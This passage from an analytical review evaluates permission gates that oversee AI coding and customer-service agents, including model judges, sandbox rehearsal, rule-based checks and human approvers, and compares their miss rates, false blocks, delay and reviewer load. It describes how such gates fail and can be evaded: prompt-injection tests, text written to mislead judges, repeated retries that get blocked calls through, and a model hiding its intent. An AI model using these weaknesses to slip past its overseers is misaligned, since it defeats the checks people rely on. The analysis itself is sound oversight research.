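The definitions of a violation also differ. In Anthropic's set, an action counts as a violation because a person objected to it. Ji and colleagues mechanically derived a list of authorised items from the ticket number, owner and environment in each request, and counted any action that touched something else, whether or not it did much harm. The two standards can conflict. Anthropic instructs its judge to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, so the judge may have been following instructions when it blocked an agent that acted on a hint. Ji and colleagues would count that as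 a false block if the agent had picked the right item.

The counts for the judged actions are more worrying than the 81%:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions (91) | 27 | 64 |
| Authorised actions (69) | 22 | 47 |

The judge blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, so it barely distinguished between them in these cases. Agents retried some blocked commands, which inflates the count of false blocks, so the judge may have been somewhat better at telling the two apart than these figures indicate. Higher stakes made it stricter but not more accurate. Between low-stakes and high-stakes requests, the miss rate over all actions fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while false blocks rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

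The likely reason is that Anthropic designed the judge not to see tool results. To know that one of two similar jobs belongs to a colleague, the judge would need the list of jobs, which is a tool result.

Auto mode made little difference to the final outcome. The agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely without it and 42 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A language model labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The test used each request only once and covered the April 2026 version. Anthropic has since given the judge more information, and Ji and colleagues' figures can't be used to tell how much that helped.

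### What the judge can observe

If a judge lacks the fact that separates a permitted action from a forbidden one, making it stricter will only reduce misses by blocking more permitted actions, as Ray's theory predicts. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. In its example, a user asks for a fresh build and the agent proposes a standard command for deleting old build files first. Depending on a file in the project, the same command can delete either the build files or the source code and its history.

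Their benchmark has 102 dangerous tasks of this kind. Each has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, differing only in the code that the command runs. Blocking a twin is therefore always a false block. They gave one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, different amounts of information:

| What the judge received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
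| The whole dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

Without a judge, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. More dialogue made the judge more suspicious of both the dangerous tasks and their safe counterparts. It could tell them apart only by the observed effects.

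CAPER, a gate built by Wu and colleagues, runs each command in a sandbox without network access and holds back the output. It then gives the judge model a short report of which files changed, which protected files the command read and which connections it attempted. The changes stay if the judge approves them; otherwise, the gate restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. Tether, a gate built by Sistla and colleagues, also runs commands on a disposable copy, but applies a fixed policy to the result. CAPER uses a model for that decision because deleting the same files may be the purpose of one task but do serious damage in another.

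With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and 3.9% of the harmless twins were blocked. Wu and colleagues ran it inside the official Claude Code program but with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, so the result reflects auto mode's design rather than Anthropic's own model. When they replaced the judge with CAPER in the same program, harm fell to 6.9% and false blocks to 2.0%. The difference was smaller on SABER, an existing benchmark with 682 tasks and a wider range of harms, where harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

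The benchmark with twins suits CAPER well because the harms it tests are deleted and overwritten files, which a before-and-after comparison is bound to reveal. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to the gate. Rehearsal also works only for actions that the gate can undo. The assistant's gate cannot send an email or pay a supplier as a test, so for those actions the judge still has to decide from the text and whatever records it can consult.

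Anthropic found that its judge did worse with more material, which seems to conflict with this result. But Anthropic had added the agent's own account and unfiltered tool results, whereas CAPER adds a short report, typically about one kilobyte, compiled by its own software. Anthropic has since moved in the same direction, and says it now tells the judge whether an upload's destination is public or private and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

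### Small judges in a running agent

Ray measured the trade-off first on isolated texts and then inside a working agent. In the isolated test, 23 models scored 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. Given one of each, the models scored the attacker's goal higher between 66% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 96% for the artificial judge in Ray's theory. Models with more parameters were not reliably better. The models saw the instructions without context, so a real gate would have more information.

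Ray then set each judge's threshold using the method that guarantees a maximum miss rate. With the maximum at 5%, every judge blocked everything. We can conclude little about the judges from this, because the method needs at least 19 labelled violations for a 5% maximum and Ray used only half of the 35 to set the thresholds. With the maximum at 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks.

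Ray used a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, for the test inside an agent. The test included 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

| | Attacks that succeeded | Calls stopped | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 45 | None | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate (judge with 7 billion parameters) | 30 | 12% | 24.3% |
| Strict gate (judge with 3 billion parameters) | 4 | 78% | 18.0% |

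The strict gate prevented 41 attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by about 70. Much of its success may be due simply to how many calls it blocked. If each attack needed a single call, a gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would have let through only about ten of the 45 attacks. The lighter gate hardly affected ordinary work, but the drop from 45 attacks to 30 was not statistically significant.

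Another of Ray's tests suggests that the strict gate's judge was poor at telling whether the user had authorised an action. The test used 123 pairs of cases that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. The judge with three billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in 56% of pairs, little better than guessing. A model with seven billion parameters did so in 97%.

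Ray also counted the attacks that succeeded only when a gate was present. In a rerun of 389 episodes, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The lighter gate prevented 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it, so it largely changed which attacks succeeded rather than how many. Some of these changes probably resulted from what the agent did after a block, and others may be ordinary variation between runs.

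These results are a poor guide to how well current commercial judges perform. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls in Anthropic's test, and nobody would use a product that blocked 78%. Ray's point about method still applies to Anthropic's March figures, which come from recorded actions and so do not measure what an agent does after a block.

### Code and a judge together

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) describes a "decision gate" that combines rules with a model's judgement. A language model first turns the company's written policy into short programs and yes-or-no questions. Before the agent changes a record, the programs check facts in the database, such as dates and amounts. A judge model called Kev answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel a booking or only asked about cancelling. Kev returns a probability for each possible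 answer and writes no text. The gate counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of at most 5%.

This gate can send a call back twice, but it lets the third version through unchecked. An agent that keeps trying will therefore get its call through, so the gate cannot guarantee any policy, not even a transfer cap.

On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark, results were mixed. The researchers compared six agents with and without the gate. Four completed more tasks in all three of their attempts when the gate was on, and two completed fewer. A breakdown for one agent, GPT-4.1, suggests where the benefit came from:

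| Version of the gate | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, with no check | 50.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Programs only | 68.0% |
| Programs and judge | 72.0% |

The programs account for most of the gain, and adding the judge raised the result by two tasks out of 50. Each version had only one run, so the smaller differences may be chance. Returning every change once, unchecked, helped another agent, gpt-oss-120b, as much as the full gate did. That agent seems to have benefited from a second try rather than from the judge's assessment.

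The choice of judge made little difference on the airline tasks. Over three runs per task, GPT-4.1 completed 67% to 72% of them with any of four ordinary language models as the judge, and about as many with Kev. On the phone-company tasks, smaller versions of Kev often did better than the largest. All eight agents improved on those tasks, but the main check there caught agents that gave up too early, which is a failure to help rather than a forbidden action. The improvement also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

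Of 260 labelled changes from the study's development runs, 101 were wrong, and 42 of these violated none of the policy questions put to the judge. This is the study's most useful figure for a buyer, because even a judge that answered every question correctly would have missed those 42 errors. The questions covered the company's policy, but the errors were departures from what the individual customer had asked for. Auto mode starts from the user's request instead, but has trouble deciding what that request covers.

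A judge can also be too strict for reasons that only a trial reveals. The researchers dropped 17 of the 86 airline questions because Kev repeatedly flagged ordinary calls as violations. They also switched off the check for giving up too early on airline tasks after it flagged 26% of the transfers to human staff in cases the agent had otherwise handled correctly.

### Judges under attack

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had its judge tested on deliberate attacks, which differ from ordinary mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic improved the judge, and Apollo tested it again, including with attacks it had not shared. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unshared attacks, the new version caught about half of those the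 old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use. It also gives no new false-block rate, so some of the improvement may come from the judge being stricter.

A second outside test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, is weak evidence about the judge because it had almost nothing left to catch. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models.

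The same test was more informative about OpenAI's equivalent, the automatic reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when the reviewer was on. That reduction of about two-thirds is far larger than Ray's lighter gate achieved. The sandbox may account for some of it, since Wu and colleagues note that by default the reviewer checks only requests that would leave the agent's workspace. OpenAI has since released a new version, and a competitor paid for the test.

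Ray found that text written to mislead a judge clearly raised the miss rate in eight of 11 judges. Ray concludes that a threshold set on ordinary data is not a security boundary, and that a guarantee needs a proven limit on how far such text can shift the judge's errors. Nobody has published such a limit for a commercial judge.

Developers of these gates therefore put other controls around the judge. Anthropic lists some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the judge should never approve, even if the user asks. It also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Wu and colleagues want their gate used alongside sandboxes and human review.

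In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the judge is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He plans to work out how to run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm if somebody misled the agents.

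## Speed and volume: gates and human approvers under load

An automated judge that misses 11% of dangerous commands is still an improvement if the person it replaces would miss more. This comparison matters more as volume grows, because a company can rent more computing power within minutes but cannot find attentive reviewers nearly as fast.

### What an approval rate can reveal

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in March. As of June, 25% of interactive sessions began in a mode that turns these requests off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance, often one broad enough to let the agent run any Python script.

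*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users let the Codex agent run every command that begins with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. That may well be true, but the rate doesn't prove it. If three requests in every 100 deserve refusal, a careful reviewer who refuses exactly those three has the same approval rate as a careless one who refuses three at random. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, and nobody takes that as evidence of carelessness. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they can push back when they want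 to. But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and they have no such reason to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

Some requests are also impossible to judge as presented. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging or exposing files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned approval off, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so a reviewer would have to read it before deciding.

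Approvals also don't reliably show what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that granted standing permission after ten approvals in a row could therefore keep allowing actions that a user had approved only out of fatigue.

### One planted command

A better test is to plant a request that everybody agrees is dangerous and record what people do. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did not run the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its model-based judge.

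The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
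| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the judge and a person to approve would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the person added very little as a second check, at least in this setting.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind each figure or say whether the planted command's position was random. If the people who got through 50 requests were mostly those who clicked fastest, part of the drop reflects differences between people rather than fatigue.

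The first of those two figures is arguably more troubling, because it shows that testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) predicts that a person will read carefully when a gate requires approval five times, and click through when it requires approval hundreds of times. Anthropic's data support the prediction about clicking through. They give less reason to think that a reviewer with few requests will read carefully, since most of the failure was present before fatigue could have set in.

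The 13.6% rate may not hold for working developers. The company that sells auto mode designed the comparison. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they would have lost nothing if a database were deleted, and some may have correctly assumed that nothing they approved could do any harm.

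The commands were also clearly dangerous, which helps a judge that sees only the text. In the ambiguous cases that Ji and colleagues wrote, auto mode barely distinguished authorised from unauthorised actions. A developer who knows which of two similar jobs belongs to a colleague might do better than the judge in such cases, but Anthropic's study did not include any. The study also does not report how many harmless requests each side refused. A judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the result has to be read alongside the 0.4% false-block rate from March, which was measured on an earlier version.

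Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is too large for most of these objections to fully explain. They cast more doubt on the size of the advantage than on its direction, at least for obvious dangers.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real work but is weaker. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand. If many users do the same, manual sessions contain riskier work and would show more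 serious harm even if both methods were equally good.

### When the queue outgrows the reviewers

Code review has longer records of what happens when machines produce work faster than people can check it. It differs from approving an agent's actions because a code reviewer reads a finished change, can usually take hours over it, and can have it reversed later, whereas an approver interrupts other work to rule on one command that may be irreversible. The records are useful mainly for showing what an organisation does when its reviewers fall behind.

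He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged changes per engineer with AI, which the company reached after ten months. By then the total volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing had grown to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review.

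The company mostly closed the gap with automation. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about 50%. In absolute numbers, the typical reviewer commented on about as many changes as before and approved twice as many without comment.

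He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and fixes after AI-written changes were no more common than new features. The lost human reviews may have been catching few problems, or the damage may take longer to appear or take forms that these measures miss, such as outages and code that is harder to maintain. The company's unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories also made it an unusually favourable case for output.

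A wider survey of public code, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), suggests that review is least common for the most automated work. It covers AI projects on GitHub from 224 organisations. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30% of changes from people who run fleets of agents. Some of that gap existed before agents were in use, because only about 50% of changes from the same kind of contributor were reviewed in early 2024.

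### Delay and cost at the gate

A rule-based gate adds almost no delay. *AgentWall* (2026) describes one for agents on personal computers, and *NOMOS* compiles one from a written policy. *NEXUS* (2026) tests a lightweight monitor against GPT-4o as a judge. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) puts fixed checks in front of a language model, and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a model to decide whether to run an action, ask the user or refuse.

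| Gate | Typical delay per decision | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in *NOMOS* | 0.003 milliseconds | 1,801 replayed calls, one at a time |
| Rules in *AgentWall* | 0.2 milliseconds | A handful of test actions on a Mac |
| Monitor in *NEXUS* | 0.2 milliseconds | 384 decisions on one processor core |
| GPT-4o, in *NEXUS* | About 1.2 seconds | 200 test cases |
| Model in *Agent-Sentry* | 1.2 seconds | A 35-billion-parameter model on two graphics processors |
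| Model in *SAFETY SENTRY* | 1.6 seconds | 277 steps on one graphics processor |

The hardware and tasks differ, so the smaller gaps in speed mean little, but a judge is clearly thousands of times slower than a rule. In one of these comparisons, the fast monitor was less accurate than GPT-4o. On the same 200 cases, it scored 0.881 and GPT-4o scored 0.956 on a measure that combines missed violations and false blocks, where 1 is perfect.

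*NOMOS* has the fairest comparison of delay, because it ran both kinds of gate on the same simulated airline customers. A conversation took an average of 20.1 seconds without a gate, 21.3 with rules, and 37.1 with a judge that read the whole dialogue before every change. The two gates did not differ significantly in how many tasks the agent completed. A judge small enough to run on the company's own machines did significantly worse than the rules on consistency over five attempts. However, the researchers were comparing their own product, the rules, with a judge they had built from another team's description.

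*AgentBouncer*, which used a model to make about eight decisions per task, raised coding agents' average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds and their cost by 38%. AgentSentinel, a similar defence that called its model about 64 times per task, increased the time by 356% and the cost by 364%. The number of model calls evidently matters at least as much as the speed of each call.

Some of the delay comes from steps other than the decision. *VIGIL* (2026) adds an average of 4.38 seconds to a run, but over 90% of that is spent having a model translate the policy into a checkable form. A company can do this translation once and store the result. The check itself takes 0.27 seconds. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), writing a permanent log entry takes 4 to 12 milliseconds, far longer than evaluating a rule, and longer still when many agents write at once.

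A slow judge does not fail the "act" test, because the gate holds the action until the judge has finished, but it does make the agent less productive. The main agent in *SAFETY SENTRY*'s test needed 3.75 seconds for each step, so checking every step lengthened the work by about 42%. Many users would accept that delay for a payment, but probably not for every file the agent reads. If the delay annoys them enough to switch the gate off, it becomes a safety problem. Anthropic describes the extra cost of auto mode as a small number of tokens (the units of text AI companies bill for) per call, and stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for it in August.

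### A fleet of 1,000 agents

Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents and each makes 500 tool calls a day. The fleet then makes

1,000 × 500 = 500,000 calls a day,

or about six a second around the clock. A rule-based gate can handle this easily. The monitor in *NEXUS* made over 4,000 decisions a second on a single processor core.

A model-based judge can also keep up, but it adds delay and expense. At 1.2 seconds per decision, about seven decisions would be in progress at any moment, or 21 if all the work fell within eight hours. Each agent would spend ten minutes a day waiting. *AgentBouncer*'s model cost about $0.0036 per task, or a twentieth of a cent per decision. At that rate, judging the whole fleet's decisions would cost roughly $230 a day. Longer tasks or a more expensive model could easily multiply that figure, but it would still be small compared with the payroll for human reviewers.

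With a false-block rate of 0.4%, the judge would stop about

0.004 × 500,000 = 2,000 legitimate calls a day.

That is two per agent, which is tolerable as long as most of them cost only a retry and do not need a person.

Now suppose that the gate sends 1% of all calls to people, who spend 30 seconds on each:

0.01 × 500,000 × 30 seconds = 150,000 seconds, or about 42 hours a day.

This is more than a full eight-hour day's work for five people. A new request would arrive every 17 seconds, day and night, so a single reviewer would keep falling further behind. Each reviewer would face about 960 requests per shift, and Anthropic's testers were blocking only one in 20 dangerous commands after 50 requests.

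The 42 hours is proportional to the number of calls, the share sent to people and the time per request, so the assumption with the widest plausible range matters most. Thirty seconds is enough to read a command but not to open the script it runs. At five minutes per request, the total rises to 417 hours, ten times as much. The share sent to people can vary far more than that:

| Calls sent to a person | Requests a day | Hours of review at 30 seconds each |
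|---|---|---|
| All | 500,000 | 4,167 |
| 10% | 50,000 | 417 |
| 7.2% | 36,000 | 300 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 42 |
| 0.03% | 150 | 1.25 |

Three of these shares come from practice. Vorwerck describes a prototype, built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, in which a small model approved 90% of actions and sent the other 10% to a person. Reviewing 10% was probably fine for one team, but this fleet would need more than 50 full-time reviewers to do it. The 7.2% and the 0.03% come from OpenAI.

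### Selective escalation

OpenAI reduced the share of agent actions that interrupt a person from 7.2% to 0.03% by adding automatic review to a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from the company's own use of Codex. The sandbox limits which files the agent can change and blocks its network access, and 9,280 of the actions stayed inside it and ran without review. The other 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and each would have interrupted somebody under manual approval. With automatic review, a second model approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

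These proportions would reduce the imaginary fleet's 300 hours of review to an hour and a quarter. Another company's proportions could be quite different, since they depend on how much of its work fits inside a sandbox. An agent that edits code can do most of its job there, while one that answers customers' emails has to reach the outside world all the time.

Fixed rules can likewise reduce how many decisions a model has to judge. *Agent-Sentry* settles most decisions with fixed checks and calls its model for only 3.1% of all decisions. This reduces the average delay per run, which has about two actions to check, from 2.4 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

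In exchange, the company has to rely on whatever decides which cases to escalate. Suppose that one call in 10,000 in the fleet is dangerous, or 50 a day, and that all of them reach the judge. On OpenAI's artificial test of overeager actions, the automatic reviewer caught 90.3%. At that rate, about five dangerous calls a day would go ahead without a person seeing them. Adding reviewers at the end of the process would not help, because they only receive calls the judge has refused. Somebody would have to check a random sample of the calls the judge approved, but there would be so few misses among half a million calls that a sample of ordinary size would rarely contain one.

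Trębacz and colleagues report that their own testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused, and they don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees. The reviewer also has no access to what an agent does inside the sandbox, and a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless.

People may assess the few remaining requests better, since a request that reaches them because a judge refused it is already suspicious and can come with an explanation. *SAFETY SENTRY* gives the reviewer a reason and a specific question. Llama Guard, a faster model in the same test, returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so the person has to examine everything again. But Anthropic planted its commands in a stream of routine requests, so its 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how people handle a rare request with a warning attached.

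Another way to save people's attention is to ask them for rules in advance instead of decisions on each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares these two approaches and an automatic mode in an experiment where participants supervise an assistant through one simulated day, with 18 actions over about 15 minutes. The session is long enough to compare the three approaches but too short to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured after 50 requests.

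### Shared records and conflicting policies

Fleet-wide caps and information barriers need a shared record, and the one Kaptein and colleagues describe takes time to catch up. At six calls a second, a record that lags by one second would typically be missing the latest six calls. Most of those would concern other suppliers and files, so the error would seldom matter. It could matter when two agents work on the same deal at the same time, which is what an information barrier is meant to catch.

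Alternatively, every gate can consult a single up-to-date record, but then agents sometimes have to wait for one another. The record is small, mostly labels and counters. A daily cap needs a separate counter for each supplier, so only payments to the same supplier have to queue. The waiting should be manageable for caps but is harder to manage for barriers, because when any agent reads a restricted file, it can change what many others are allowed to do.

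Delegation complicates the shared record, because a second agent's answer may return confidential data to the first. Kaptein and colleagues propose passing back at least the highest sensitivity level and any barriers involved. They don't settle how much more to pass back, or whether a violation by the second agent should count against the first.

Policies can also conflict with each other, and this problem grows with the number of policies. One department may require agents to record the customer's name with every refund, while another forbids personal data in logs. Each rule is reasonable, but a gate that enforces both will block every refund. A company with 4,000 rules has about eight million pairs to check. Software can find outright contradictions, but finding blocks caused by many low scores adding up requires simulations on realistic records of agents' work. Kaptein and colleagues write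 that the tools for this do not yet exist.

They also propose a fleet-wide limit on total expected violations, but give no rule for which tasks to stop when the fleet reaches it. A company could stop the newest, riskiest or least valuable tasks, and each choice would give different departments reason to object.

Hardly any of this has been tested in a working fleet. Kaptein and colleagues had not yet measured the delay their own gate adds to each step. No one seems to have published field measurements of how often gates act on outdated shared records, how often one department's rules block another's work, or how long agents wait for a person at busy times. Some of these figures probably exist, because OpenAI monitors added delay and user overrides for Codex.
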